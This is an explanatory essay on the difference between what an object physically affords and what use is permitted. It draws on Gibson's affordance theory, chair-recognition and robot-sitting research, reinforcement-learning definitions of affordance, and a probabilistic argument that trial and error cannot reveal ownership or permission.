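# Affordance and sanctioned use: why "can be sat on" differs from "is a seat"

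## What an object allows, what it is for, and what one may do with it

An affordance is an action that an object makes physically possible for an agent with a given body and abilities. A sanctioned use is one that an owner, a rule or the person concerned permits here and now. The two coincide for most things people handle in a day. A kitchen chair, for example, can hold a sitter, and nobody minds if someone sits on it. They differ when a museum ropes off a chair, or when the last empty seat on a crowded train has a coat on it. Psychologists have studied affordances since the 1960s, mostly by asking how people and other animals see what they can do. The word "seat" makes it easy to miss that whether they may do it is a separate question.

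### Gibson's affordances

The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" in *The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems* (1966). He wanted a substitute for "values", which he thought carried too much old philosophy, and he meant by it "simply what things furnish, for good or ill". His fuller account, *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), defined the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, and kept the clause about good and ill. An affordance is therefore not a recommendation. A knife affords cutting or being cut, depending on how someone holds it, and the brink of a cliff affords both walking along and falling off.

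Sitting was one of Gibson's examples. A surface affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal and rigid enough for its weight. If it is also knee-high, it affords sitting. Colour, texture and origin are irrelevant, so a ledge can afford sitting as well as a couch can. Each condition is relative to the animal's body. A surface that is knee-high to an adult is not knee-high to a child, and the surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse. *The Embodiment of Architectural Experience* (2022) illustrates this with a chair. An adult can sit on it or stand on it to change a light bulb, while a baby can hide under it or use it for support when standing up.

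People are fairly good at seeing these proportions. *Information Is Where You Find It* (2021) recounts an experiment in which large and small participants judged from about five metres away whether they could walk through a gap without turning their shoulders. The large participants needed a wider gap before they said yes. Observers can make similar judgements about other people's bodies. In *Perception of affordances from dynamic displays*, they judged the greatest height at which tall and short people could sit. When the researchers expressed each answer as a proportion of the sitter's leg length, the answers put the sitters in the right order.

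Gibson also insisted that an affordance stays the same when the observer's needs change. The bench affords sitting both to a tired walker who notices it and to a rested one who walks past. His own example was a postbox, which he thought affords mailing a letter to anyone who writes letters and lives where there is a postal service. This stretches the term a good deal, because an iron box with a slot physically accepts anything that fits, and only a postal service makes it a place to mail letters. Psychologists still argue about what affordances are and how they work, according to the commentary *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026). One long-running dispute is whether they are properties of objects, as fragility is a property of glass, or relations between an object and an animal. The narrow physical reading is the useful one for telling possibility from permission,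 because the wide reading, which counts mailing letters as an affordance, already includes some of the convention.

An object can also appear to afford something it does not. Gibson mentions the adult who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway. In April 2025 a visitor to the Palazzo Maffei, a museum in Verona, made a comparable mistake with a chair. Smithsonian magazine's *Museumgoers Accidentally Break Fragile Crystal-Covered Chair Inspired by Vincent van Gogh Painting* describes how a woman hovered over a sculpture by the artist Nicola Bolla while a man took her picture. The man then tried the same pose, fell back onto the piece and broke its front legs. The sculpture is shaped like a chair but has no internal structure. It stood on a small platform, and signs in Italian and English warned visitors not to touch it or sit on it. The pair had waited for a guard to leave the room,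 which suggests they knew they were not allowed to sit on the sculpture but misjudged whether it could hold a person.

Often the physics is itself a matter of odds. Franchak and Adolph (2014), in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, took people who had walked repeatedly through openings of different widths and fitted a curve to each person's share of successful passages:

P(success at width x) = Φ((x − μ) / σ)

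Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. μ is the width at which a person gets through half the time, and σ sets how gradually the curve rises. μ was 46.6 cm for a narrow-shouldered woman and 55.2 cm for a broad-shouldered man, so at 50 cm she can walk straight through nearly every time and he almost never can. Researchers who want a yes or no answer have to choose a cut-off, and Franchak and Adolph list earlier studies that used 50%, 67% or 75% success. The choice hardly matters for doorways, but under all three cut-offs, a glass table that failed to hold one sitter in five would still count as something that can be sat on.

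### Three claims in one word

Gibson lists the conditions for sitting and adds that we call a surface that meets them a seat. He did not think the name mattered much. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend or a hammer, and in his view someone who knows what can be done with it may call it whatever they please. But the word "seat" can mislead a person deciding where to sit, because people use it to make three different claims.

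"Can be sat on" describes an affordance, which depends on the object and the sitter's body. Anyone can test it by sitting down, or by simulating a body sitting down, as some robotics researchers have done.

When we say an object "is for sitting on", we describe its intended function, which is what its maker made it for or what people have kept and reproduced it for. This function depends on the object's history, so a chair keeps it while somebody stands on the chair to reach a shelf, and usually keeps it when damaged. The psychologist Alan Costall calls the conventional use of an artifact its canonical affordance.

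Sanctioned use, or "may be sat on now", depends on who wants to sit, where and when, and on who has the authority to agree. A theatre seat is reserved for one ticket-holder tonight and another tomorrow. Permission can begin or end without any change in the object, as when a host invites a guest to sit or a curator stops visitors from sitting on old chairs to prevent further wear.

A sign that withdraws permission to use an object sometimes also changes its affordance slightly. In one English abbey that became a family house, a teasel, a prickly dried flower head, lies on each of the old chairs. It signals that visitors may not sit there, and it also makes the chair unpleasant to sit on. A rope across a chair's arms is more purely a sign, because anyone can unhook it and sit comfortably.

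### Eight things to sit on

Suppose that an ordinary adult, a guest or a passer-by, would like to sit down. Here are eight candidates, scored on the three claims.

| Object | Can be sat on | Is for sitting on | May be sat on now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen chair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low wall | Yes | No | Yes |
| Roped-off antique chair | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chair holding a stranger's coat | Yes | Yes | No |
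| Glass table that would bear one sitter and might crack | Yes | No | No |
| Large sleeping dog | Yes | No | No |
| Stranger's lap | Yes | No | No |
| Chair whose seat has fallen out | No | Yes | Not applicable |

Some of these scores need defending. The builder of the low wall meant it as a boundary, but nobody objects when walkers on the public pavement beside it sit down to rest. The dog is big enough to take a person's weight, at least briefly, and a lap is about as horizontal and knee-high as furniture. Both count as things that can be sat on because an affordance can be harmful, and here the harm would fall mostly on the dog. The chair without its seat is still for sitting on, just as a stopped clock is still for telling the time. Whether one may sit on the chair has no practical importance until somebody mends it.

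Experiments have tested how well a coat holds a seat. The psychologist Robert Sommer studied how people defend seats in university library reading rooms. In some trials, described in the textbook chapter *Proxemics* (2017), an experimenter left a jacket or a pile of books to mark the place and went away. The more valuable the marker, the longer it kept others away. Less valuable markers also worked if the experimenter had asked a neighbour to save the chair, although this protection weakened as the absence lengthened. *Reactions to invasions of marked seats at a race track* (1977) looked at what neighbours do when someone takes a marked seat anyway. A neighbour defended the seat in 20 of the 32 cases where one was present, and a defence was no more likely with two neighbours than with one. So most bystanders treated the seat as taken. The "no" in the table is therefore firmer for a good coat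 left a minute ago than for a newspaper left an hour ago.

Seven of the eight things can be sat on, but only two of those, the kitchen chair and the low wall, may be sat on. A person who inferred "I may sit on it" from "I can sit on it" would be right two times in seven, or about 29%. Statisticians call this figure the precision of a rule, meaning the share of the things it picks out that have the property. Choosing blindly among all eight would be right two times in eight, or 25%, which is only slightly worse, because testing whether an object can support a person rules out only the broken chair.

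The rule "made as a seat" fails too. Four of the objects are made for sitting on and three of those are still usable, but the guest may use only one of the three, the kitchen chair. The rule also excludes the wall, which is fine to sit on.

These fractions come from a hand-picked list, and in a normal kitchen they would be much higher. Rescoring a doubtful row does not make either rule reliable. If the owner of the coat has gone home for good, the fraction for sittability rises to three in seven. If the glass table is too risky to count as sittable, the fraction is two in six.

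Comparing the rows gives a stronger argument. The kitchen chair, the antique chair and the chair with the coat have the same scores for "can be sat on" and "is for sitting on", but they differ on permission. The low wall and the glass table also match each other on both scores and differ on permission. No rule that uses only those two scores can distinguish the objects within either group. The most accurate such rule is to refuse every time, which is right for five of the seven objects that can hold a sitter but wrongly forbids sitting on the other two.

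### Purpose, ownership, fragility, persons and animals

The two facts omit, or only partly cover, four kinds of content. Purpose comes to mind first, but it is a rather loose guide to what one may do with an object. A glass table is for plates and cups, which gives a guest some reason to keep off it. Yet it is fine to sit on the wall, which has another purpose, and the antique chair is off limits even though it is for sitting.

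Who gets a say in how an object is used depends on ownership in a broad sense, which includes temporary claims. A museum owns its antique chair outright, while a stranger who leaves a coat on a chair has a temporary claim to it, even though it belongs to the library or the railway.

Fragility is partly a matter of physics. A curve like those Franchak and Adolph fit could give the probability that the glass holds. It would leave out how great the loss would be if the table cracked and who would bear it, which make the risk acceptable for the table's owner and unacceptable for a guest. The antique chair may be fragile in a slower way, able to hold each visitor but still wear out after a thousand of them.

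Sitting on a person or an animal can be wrong even when there is no owner to object and nothing gets broken. Gibson wrote of the other person that "It is an object, although it is not merely an object", and observed that animate things touch back when touched and strike back when struck. It is wrong to sit on a stray dog, even though the dog belongs to nobody and would probably survive. Whether one may sit on a lap depends on whose it is and whether that person agrees, as a friend might.

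The kinds overlap freely. Bolla's sculpture belonged to someone else, could not take a man's weight, and was there to be looked at.

An agent that learns by acting, such as a household robot, forms interaction-derived concepts, which are categories based on the physical results of its actions, like "what holds me when I sit". That category includes a kitchen chair, a stranger's lap and a sleeping dog, so the robot would need other information to learn which of them it should not sit on.

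## The view that a seat is whatever can be sat on

On this view, a seat is whatever a person can sit on, and how it looks and who made it matter only so far as they affect the sitting. Computer scientists have built recognition programs on this idea since the early 1990s. The category includes a stranger's lap as well as a kitchen chair, so it is a bad guide to where one may sit, but it could still be a good account of what a seat is.

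### The case for going by action

Chairs vary so much in shape that it is hard to identify a visual feature they all share. The Merriam-Webster dictionary says only that they "typically" have four legs and a back, since beanbags and office chairs on a single column do not have four legs. But people can sit on all of them. Wu, Misra and Chirikjian (2019), in *Is That a Chair?*, quote the dictionary and object on practical grounds that a humanoid robot with only the label "chair" for an object lacks information about how to sit on it. Information that the object can hold a sitter, and which way up, would give the robot something to act on.

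Gibson cared even less about labels. In a sidebar headed "To perceive an affordance is not to classify an object", he cites the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that things with the same name need not share a set of defining features and may have only a "family resemblance". People can still learn to use such things. Gibson also thought that infants notice what an object affords before its colour or form.

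Gibson's argument does not quite support the view that a seat is whatever can be sat on. He wanted to show that an animal can act well without fixed categories. Someone who defines a seat this way keeps the category and gives it a necessary and sufficient condition, something Wittgenstein doubted anyone could do. On both views, though, one first finds out what the object allows and names it later.

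Another argument for this view is that a learner may need fewer examples. A learner that goes by appearance has to see enough chairs to cover the variety, and it may still fail to recognize a new design. If it tests whether something can be sat on, it only has to get that test right, and a few chairs may be enough for that. The history of computer vision gives some evidence for this.

### Recognising chairs without a picture of one

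Around 1990, a typical vision system stored an exact geometric model of every object it had to recognise, but nobody could foresee all the shapes a chair might take. Stark and Bowyer (1991) instead stored a list of requirements that a chair must meet. Their program received a three-dimensional shape, in any orientation, only as a list of faces and corners, and checked whether some part of it could serve as a seat.

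It had five kinds of test. One compared the angles of surfaces, since a seat should lie roughly parallel to the ground. Another compared widths, depths and heights with ranges from ergonomic research, to catch surfaces that were too small for a sitter or so large that they were more like table tops. A stability test checked that a vertical line from the centre of mass fell inside the area between the points of contact with the ground, first with the seat empty and then with a person's weight at various places on it. The other two checked that a backrest was close enough to the seat and that the sitter's legs and torso had room.

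Stark and Bowyer describe how the program classifies one armchair. It starts with three surfaces of about the right size: the seat, the back and the underside of the seat. It rejects the back because nothing holds it up at sitting height when the chair is turned to make it level. The underside can be at the right height when the chair is upside down, but the chair does not stand stably that way, so only the seat remains. The program then finds a back support and a pair of arm supports and reports an armchair, although it contains no model of what an armchair looks like.

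They tried it on 101 objects, which the people who drew them had labelled as chairs or non-chairs by intuition. It recognised 37 of the 38 chairs, but it also accepted 17 of the 63 non-chairs. So nearly a third of the 54 objects it accepted were not chairs according to those labels. One of them was a trash can, which it accepted because a person could turn it over and sit on the bottom.

Whether it is an error to classify the trash can as a chair depends on the question. A person who needs to sit down and has nothing else may be glad of it, and Stark and Bowyer note that every object in this group could function as a chair. But the designers were asked, in effect, what the object is, and no ordinary speaker would call an upturned bin a chair. The pattern persisted when the project grew to more than 250 objects and further categories. Stark and Bowyer report in *Indexing Function-Based Categories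 for Generic Recognition* that the largest disagreements with human labels involved objects that could serve a category's function in some novel orientation. They attribute this to the purely functional definition, so a better program of the same kind would still classify the bin as a chair.

Shape alone doesn't show whether a seat will bend or give way. Stark (1994), in *Recognizing Object Function Through Reasoning About 3-D Shape and Dynamic Physical Properties*, therefore added a second stage. Shape analysis suggested a function and planned test forces for particular parts, and the way those parts deformed confirmed or ruled out that function. Bowyer's *Object Recognition Based on Functionality* lists among the project's publications a 1998 overview of GRUFF-I, a system that planned such interactions with furniture and dishes.

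Grabner, Gall and Van Gool (2011), in *What Makes a Chair a Chair?*, applied the idea to whole scenes. They fitted a virtual human figure in a sitting pose to a three-dimensional model of a scene, which can be built from depth-camera data or photographs. The fit depended on how close the body's surface came to surrounding surfaces and whether it intersected them. This produced a map of how likely each place was to afford sitting. After training on a few chairs, the detector also found benches and sofas, as expected if it had learned to recognize places to sit rather than the shape of chairs. Other researchers have described objects by the poses of real people rather than a virtual figure, which also captures how people commonly use the objects.

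Grabner and colleagues presented function as a cue that complements appearance, not as a replacement for it. Their human figure also had no weight, so a wet cardboard sofa that would collapse under a person would fit the figure as well as a real sofa.

### Fifty-four attempts to sit down

Wu and colleagues model the sitter as a body that can fall. Under what they call an interaction-based definition, a chair is an object that can rest stably on a flat, level surface in a way that lets a typical human sit on it stably and above the ground. Sitting means that the buttocks and thighs support the body while the torso stays more or less upright.

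The program receives a three-dimensional model in a random orientation, so it first finds the poses in which the object can stand. It repeatedly drops the model onto a simulated floor, tilting it by a further 18 degrees each time, and follows each fall for about four seconds. If the object is at rest by the end, the program keeps that pose. It discards duplicates that differ only by sliding or turning the object on the floor, because a chair is usable whichever way it faces.

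The program then drops the sitter, a jointed, half-seated figure without arms or feet, onto the object. For each stable pose, it turns the object to 18 headings and drops the figure from three positions at each, for a total of 54 trials.

A trial counts as a correct sitting only if it meets conditions on posture, height and contact. Posture has two scores, and lower is better for both. The joint score J adds up the differences between the figure's joint angles and those of a model sitting posture:

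J = Σ wᵢ |θᵢ − θᵢ*|

θᵢ is the angle of joint i after the fall, θᵢ* is the angle in the model posture and wᵢ is a weight, which is zero for joints that matter little to sitting. The rotation score L does something similar for the tilt of the chest, pelvis and thighs, so that a figure with its knees nicely bent but lying on its back scores badly. The height H has to fall within set limits. Both thighs must touch the object, and so must the chest or the head.

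The program picks the most promising stable pose and calculates a sitting quality for it:

S = N H̄² / (J̄ L̄)

N is the number of correct sittings out of 54, and the bars mark averages over those sittings. An object gets a high S if the figure often lands on it at a good height and in a good posture. The program classifies the object as a chair if either S or N is large enough, and the quality per correct sitting is not too low.

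Wu and colleagues used 30 chair models to set up the method. They dropped the figure onto these models by hand to obtain the starting posture, the reference sitting posture and various thresholds, and they squared the height because that worked better on these examples. The test set had 300 other models, 100 labelled as chairs in the dataset and 200 from 20 other classes of household object, such as beds, desks, bathtubs and cups. For comparison, they retrained two neural networks that classify an object from pictures taken from different angles around it.

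| Method | Orientation of the objects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated sitting | Random | 97.0% |
| Network with 20 views | Random | 83.0% |
| Network with 12 views | Random | 86.3% |
| Network with 20 views | Upright | 99.3% |
| Network with 12 views | Upright | 99.0% |

A program that always answered "not a chair" would score about 67%, so the networks lost roughly half their advantage over that baseline when the objects were tipped. The simulation turns the object upright by itself. The networks did slightly better than the simulation on upright objects, though, and most chairs in a house are upright.

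The networks were trained on 9,843 models, 889 of them chairs, while the simulation used only 30 chairs. This supports the argument from economy, but Wu and colleagues had already supplied a human body, the laws of motion and a definition of sitting. They used the 30 chairs to adjust a test that people had designed. An agent that had to discover sitting for itself would presumably need much more experience.

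### Which chairs lost their label

Volunteers judged two of the 100 chair models in the test set impossible to sit on. One has no seat and the other has only two legs. The dataset labels both as chairs, but Wu and colleagues relabelled them as non-chairs because they do not afford sitting.

Where the affordance and the label conflicted, Wu and colleagues went by the affordance. That is a natural choice given their definition, but it assumes the point in dispute. A chair without a seat is still a chair by its intended function, and an ordinary speaker would probably agree.

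The choice of labels changes the scores only slightly. The simulation found no pose in which its figure could sit on either model, so the revised labels gave it two more correct answers. On the original labels, it would have scored 96.3% instead of 97.0%. Both networks classified the two models as chairs when shown them upright. If Wu and colleagues also scored the networks on the revised labels, as seems likely, the 20-view network's 99.3% means that it made two errors in 300, both on these models, and would have scored 100% on the original labels.

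Wu and colleagues made no correction in the other direction. A person can sit upright on the edge of a bed, a desk or a table, stably and above the ground, so the definition as worded would count all three as chairs. Yet they kept the models of these objects labeled as non-chairs and counted the simulation as correct when it rejected them. The simulation could reject them largely because it required the chest or head to touch the object. Wu and colleagues treat back support as part of their definition, although its wording mentions only the buttocks and thighs. This requirement would normally also exclude a stool and the low wall that walkers rest on.

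So the program tests for something narrower than "can be sat on". It looks for sitting in a posture that its designers took from chairs. Stark and Bowyer's most general category required only a suitable surface and stable support, so a trash can qualified. The stricter test agrees better with ordinary labels because the choice of posture already reflects some of what people mean by "chair". This is sensible engineering, but it weakens the claim that the physical affordance alone determines the category.

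At 97.0% accuracy, the simulation made nine errors. Wu and colleagues illustrate two of them, in which it mistook a TV stand and a radio for chairs. The TV stand had an open cabinet door and the radio had its antenna up, and the simulated figure leaned back on them. A real door would swing on its hinges and a real antenna would fold or bend, but the program treats every object as a single rigid body, so both held firm and served as backrests.

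The size of the sitter probably contributed. Wu and colleagues scale the figure to the object, so they tested the radio with a radio-sized figure. Gibson required a seat to be knee-high to a particular person, and scaling removes most of that condition. Stark and Bowyer, by contrast, normally worked in real units, so an object could be too small to sit on.

Rigidity also means that nothing in the simulation can break. The simulation gives every object the density of wood and does not test how much load a leg can take, so it might well have classified Nicola Bolla's crystal-covered chair in Verona as something that can be sat on.

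It would also have been the only item of its kind. None of the 300 models represented a sound chair that people were forbidden to use, because the models did not include signs of restriction such as a rope across the arms or someone's coat on the seat. The 97.0% is therefore evidence only about recognising chairs. A program could have earned that score without any grasp of permission, since the test's physical data could not show whether it had one.

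### A bear on a pile of books

The group then tested the method with real robots. *Put the Bear on the Chair!* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2021) describes a small humanoid robot that seated a teddy bear on children's chairs. A robot arm with a depth camera scanned the chair, the program simulated sitting on it to find the best position, and the humanoid walked over and put the bear there. On 12 chairs new to the system, it succeeded in 68 of 72 trials. Five human judges decided each result by majority. All four failures involved a step stool whose seat was too shallow for the simulated figure.

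One of the 12 was a pile of books and boxes rather than an ordinary chair, and the robot seated the bear on it in all six trials. This result shows the view at its best, because a system that relied on the look of chairs or on a maker's intention would have had little reason to try the pile. The trials did not address whether the owner of the books would want them used as a seat.

The humanoid could treat a chair as unavailable, but only in the sense that it could not find a path to it. If the chair faced the robot arm or the edge of the work area, the humanoid could not reach it from the front, so it asked a person to turn the chair by a specified number of degrees. In 12 trials the researchers told the person to disobey the first request, and the humanoid made a new plan and asked again. The chair ended up accessible in all 34 trials that reached the stage of asking for help. A reserved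 seat with a clear floor in front of it would also have counted as accessible.

In *Prepare the Chair for the Bear!* (Meng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the robot no longer knew in advance that the object was a chair. The arm scanned the object, turned it over by one of the handles the researchers had attached, and scanned the hidden side. If the simulation found a way to sit on it, the arm set the object upright and the humanoid brought the bear. The system classified six chairs and six other objects correctly in all 45 trials, and it seated the bear in 29 of the 30 trials with chairs. In the other, the bear ended up with its head propped on the backrest, and three of the five judges did not count that as sitting.

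Turning the object over to complete the scan improved the program's accuracy. The program found the right way up for the chair every time with the complete scan, but only 80% of the time with the first scan alone. The failures involved chairs that were overturned or lying on their sides. This is direct evidence that an agent can learn about an affordance by handling a thing as well as by looking at it, which is the main hope for interaction-derived concepts.

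Meng and colleagues tested that promise by asking volunteers whether the object was a chair that could be sat on, whether it had ended up upright and accessible to the robot, and whether the bear was properly seated. The researchers describe the bear as a stand-in for an elderly person, a hospital patient or a child. On a hospital ward, a chair that another patient's husband has just left to fetch coffee would get a yes to all three questions, even though he is coming back to it.

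### Affordances as actions that achieve an effect

Simulated sitters work only for sitting, and pouring or cutting would each need a new simulation. Reinforcement learning offers a more general definition of affordance. In this branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each step, the agent takes an action in the current state of the world, and the world moves to a new state, possibly with an element of chance.

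Khetarpal and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, define affordances in these terms. They begin with an intent, which is the result that an action is supposed to have, expressed as a target distribution over the states that follow it. An affordance is then the set of pairs of states and actions that achieve the intent closely enough. In symbols:

AF = {(s, a) : d(P(· | s, a), I(s, a)) ≤ ε}

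P gives the actual probabilities of the next states when the agent takes action a in state s. I gives the intended probabilities, d measures the distance between the two, and ε is the tolerance. In a simple grid world where the intent is to move left, the affordance includes stepping left in open space but not into a wall.

Suppose that the glass table holds four out of five people who sit on it, that the intent is to end up seated, and that d measures the probability of outcomes other than the intended one. The distance is then 0.2, so sitting on the table is part of the affordance only if the tolerance ε is at least 0.2. Choosing ε is the same choice of cut-off that Franchak and Adolph describe for doorways.

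Khetarpal and colleagues use affordances to rule out actions that cannot work, so that an agent has fewer to consider. They define affordances by intent rather than reward so that the affordances can carry over between environments that reward different things. Their example is a coffee machine, which affords making coffee because one can get coffee from it.

This definition separates what is possible from what is approved more clearly than the word "seat" does. If a museum penalises its robot for sitting on an antique chair, the reward for that action falls, but the chair still holds the robot, so the state-action pair stays in the affordance. An engineer who wants the robot to stay off the chair must put that into the reward or a separate constraint, because no choice of ε will do it.

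Some researchers who apply reinforcement learning to affordances include reward. In *Rediscovering Affordance*, Liao, Todi and colleagues (2022) propose that people discover what a knob or button affords by trying movements and noticing which succeed. If someone pushes a dial and nothing happens, the expected value of pushing falls and they try turning it. The team built a virtual robot with an arm and eyes that learned about such controls in this way. Its behaviour followed the trends in their human data, although people adapted faster.

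A reward could in principle represent anything, including an objection from the dial's owner, but in the theory of Liao and colleagues it represents success and failure. The robot would therefore learn that a fire alarm affords pressing in the same way it learns that a doorbell does.

Later work has extended the idea to software. *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) uses a generative model to work out affordances for an agent that operates a computer interface. The researchers prompt the model to examine a screenshot and write code that returns the actions that would serve a given intent. Each entry in the output has two fields, one for the name of an action, such as pressing a key, and one for the coordinates of a box around the relevant object. For the intent of submitting a form, an entry would give a click and the rectangle around the button, but not whether the account holder has agreed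 to send the form.

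## Why physical trial cannot reveal permission

An agent that has clicked every button on a screen, or sat on everything in a house, knows a lot about what those actions do. But a short argument from probability theory shows that if permission makes no difference to anything the agent observes, it cannot learn which of those actions are permitted, however much it practices. It is harder to settle whether that condition holds in a world full of people.

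### Every permission fits the same record

Let T(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For the glass table that holds four sitters in five, T is 80% for the sitter ending up seated and 20% for the table cracking. Let P(s, a) be 1 if the agent is permitted to take action a in state s and 0 if it is not.

The agent acts for a while and keeps a record D of states and actions. The probability of that record is

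Pr(D | T, P) = Pr(s₀) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) T(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

s₀ is the starting state, hₜ is everything the agent has observed by step t, and π is its rule for choosing actions. P appears on the left but not on the right, so every assignment of permissions gives the record the same probability. Bayes' rule raises the probability of a hypothesis only if it predicted the evidence better than its rivals did on average. Here all the rivals tie, and the result is

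Pr(P | T, D) = Pr(P | T)

For any given physics, then, the trials leave the agent's beliefs about permission unchanged, so its posterior equals its prior. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort the eight objects scored earlier into allowed and forbidden. An agent that starts out thinking them equally likely will still think so after sitting on each object a thousand times.

What a trial implies about permission depends on the T in that equation. Suppose the designer has told the agent that delicate furniture is usually off limits. If a chair creaks under the agent's weight, that is evidence that the agent should not be sitting there, because the creak suggests that the chair is delicate. By itself, the creak suggests only that the chair is delicate, and the agent needs the designer's statement to infer anything about permission. If the designer had said that delicate furniture is usually free to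 use, the same creak would have made the agent more confident that it was allowed to sit there.

Reinforcement learning has a formal counterpart to this argument. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) study agents whose rewards are shown or hidden by a monitor, such as a human supervisor. If the supervisor leaves, the feedback stops but the task stays the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. Two worlds are indistinguishable if every possible record, of any length, has the same probability in both, as happens when they differ only in rewards the monitor never shows. If a forbidden use carries a reward of −1 that the monitor never shows, the agent cannot learn that the use is forbidden.

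In the extreme case, the agent never sees any reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) calls such a problem "hopeless" because any behavior would be optimal under some reward function that fits the agent's experience.

Engineers can use this independence. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a method in which an agent first explores without any reward, then computes near-optimal behaviour for any number of reward functions supplied afterwards. The same exploration could serve a function that penalises sitting on an antique chair and another that rewards it, so it cannot be evidence for either.

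An agent could also assume the worst about anything it cannot find out. Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest. It can never see the result of going left, so after enough attempts it rules out going left and takes the gold. A household robot with this policy would stay off any chair that nobody had approved. This is prudent, but the robot would refuse to sit on a low wall just as it would refuse to sit on a stranger's lap. The policy also needs at least one action that the agent knows is acceptable. If the robot had to assume the worst about standing still as well, all its options would look equally bad.

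### Two rooms with the same chairs

Suppose Ana and Ben furnish two rooms exactly alike, each with two identical chairs. In the first room, the left chair belongs to Ana, who lets anybody use it, and the right chair belongs to Ben, who lets nobody use it. In the second room, Ben owns the left chair and Ana owns the right, and each applies the same rule as before.

A robot left alone in each room can sit on all four chairs any number of times. They hold it equally well, at the same height and with the same slight give in the seat, so T is the same in both rooms, but P is reversed. Any rule based on the physics will pick the same chair in both rooms, so it will be right in one and wrong in the other.

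David Hume argued in *Some farther reflections concerning justice and injustice*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* published in 1740, that property cannot consist in an object's sensible qualities, because these "may continue invariably the same, while the property changes". For the same reason, it cannot consist in the object's relations to other inanimate things. He concluded that property consists in the object's relation to intelligent beings, and that it affects only the mind, by giving people a sense of duty to leave the object alone. Hume also observed that a right can begin or end in an instant. Someone who hires a horse for a day has as full a right to use it that day as its owner has on any other. A rider who tried the horse just before and just after the hire ended would feel no difference.

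Ownership presumably depends on physical facts, including facts about people's brains. Ana remembers buying her chair, for example, and Ben may keep a receipt in a drawer. The two rooms therefore cannot belong to worlds that are identical in every physical respect, but the argument requires only that sitting on a chair does not reveal those facts to the agent. If the robot opened the drawer and read the receipt, it would learn something about P by reading rather than by sitting on the chair.

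### What trial does teach

Of the four kinds of content that bear on permission, fragility is the one an agent can best learn by trial. An intact table and a broken one are physically different, so an agent that sits on enough glass tables will learn how often they break, but not that breaking them is bad. People break eggs, walnuts and piñatas on purpose, and cracking a walnut is physically similar to cracking a vase.

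An agent with aims of its own could have some reason not to break a table today if it wants to sit on it tomorrow. That reason concerns only the agent's own loss, so it disappears if the agent is just passing through. It doesn't include the loss to the owner, who may have inherited the table.

Trial gives indirect evidence of purpose. An agent could discover that a seat is curved to fit the human body, which probably means it is there for sitting on, but to infer this the agent has to know that people make things to suit their intended uses. Two chairs could also have the same curves even though one was made as furniture and the other as sculpture. Even if the robot identified every chair's purpose correctly, it could not determine permission from that in Ana and Ben's rooms, because all four chairs are for sitting on.

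Unlike furniture, people and animals can respond to being sat on. A dog may wake up and growl, and a person may push the sitter off their lap. These physical outcomes of the trial look like evidence about permission, but they can be absent even when sitting is wrong, as with a heavily sedated dog or an unconscious patient. Sitting on an unconscious person might produce much the same physical result as sitting on a firm cushion.

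### When the trial is the offence

Even where an agent could learn about permission by trying, it might learn too late. A court opinion in the legal text *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms* concerns someone who entered and surveyed another person's uncultivated, unenclosed land under an unfounded claim to own it. The court held that marking trees during the survey would affect only the degree of the injury, because "It is the entry that constitutes the trespass". If the surveyor had walked onto the land to find out whether he was allowed there, he would already have trespassed. Likewise, if someone has not agreed to be touched, touching them to find out whether they mind is already touching them without their agreement.

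This is awkward for the cautious agent that Kazemipour and colleagues describe, which avoids the unobservable option only "after sufficient attempts" have failed to show its outcome. Their algorithm sends the agent back to actions whose rewards it has not yet seen, in case it has been unlucky. In a museum, the agent would sit on the antique chair several times before deciding to avoid it.

Simulated sitting, as in the program of Wu and colleagues, does not put anyone's furniture at risk. But a simulated chair has an owner only if the programmer gives it one, so a robot could learn from the simulation only the rules about permission that the programmer already knew.

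### What if people react?

When other people are present, permission usually does leave a trace in the agent's experience, contrary to what the argument so far assumes. Ben will complain if he finds the robot in his chair, and Ana will not. By Hume's own account, ownership affects people's minds, and so it affects how they act. An agent that tried enough things in front of enough people could therefore learn which uses people object to, and later predict their objections without provoking them.

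Liao and Holz (2025), in *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality*, base their theory of affordance on computational rationality, which treats people as making the best decisions they can with limited information and limited time to think. On this theory, people cannot directly observe what is physically feasible, so they build an internal model of the world. For each action, they use the model to estimate both their confidence that they can carry it out and its predicted utility, meaning how good or bad they expect the result to be. A person can be sure of being able to tap someone else on the head and still not do it, because the predicted utility is negative.

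People learn both quantities by trial and error, much as in Liao's earlier account of knobs and buttons, but in an unfamiliar situation they can imagine the action first. Liao and Holz give the social example of someone who imagines tapping another person's forehead, foresees the offence and refrains. With experience, the person recognises such cases without imagining the action first. If this is right, an agent could learn when it may sit on other people's chairs in much the same way as it learns which doors are stiff.

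The theory keeps "can" separate from "had better not" and explains how one learner could acquire both, but the evidence for it is thin. Liao and Holz gave eight participants aged 25 to 30 a series of thought experiments. In one, the participants imagined crossing a sturdy plank between two buildings to collect $100. With a safety net below, all eight said they could cross. With no net and a drop of several hundred feet, five said they could not, and the other three said they could but would not. Liao and Holz attribute the change to utility, since the plank was the same. But five people described it as a loss of ability, so perhaps their confidence fell as well. The other scenarios involved an egg, lottery tickets, stepping stones and stuck doors. None tested whether people learn a social rule by simulating reactions.

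Suppose the theory is correct anyway, and take a chair that is as likely to be reserved as free. Assume that bystanders object 62.5% of the time when it is reserved, which is how often neighbours defended marked seats at the race track, and 5% of the time, by mistake, when it is free. One objection then raises the probability that the chair is reserved from 50% to about 93%, and silence lowers it to about 28%.

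In an empty room, silence is certain whether or not the chair is reserved, so the probability that it is reserved stays at 50%. An agent that treated each silent visit as though a bystander had been there and raised no objection would wrongly lower its estimate to about 6% after three visits.

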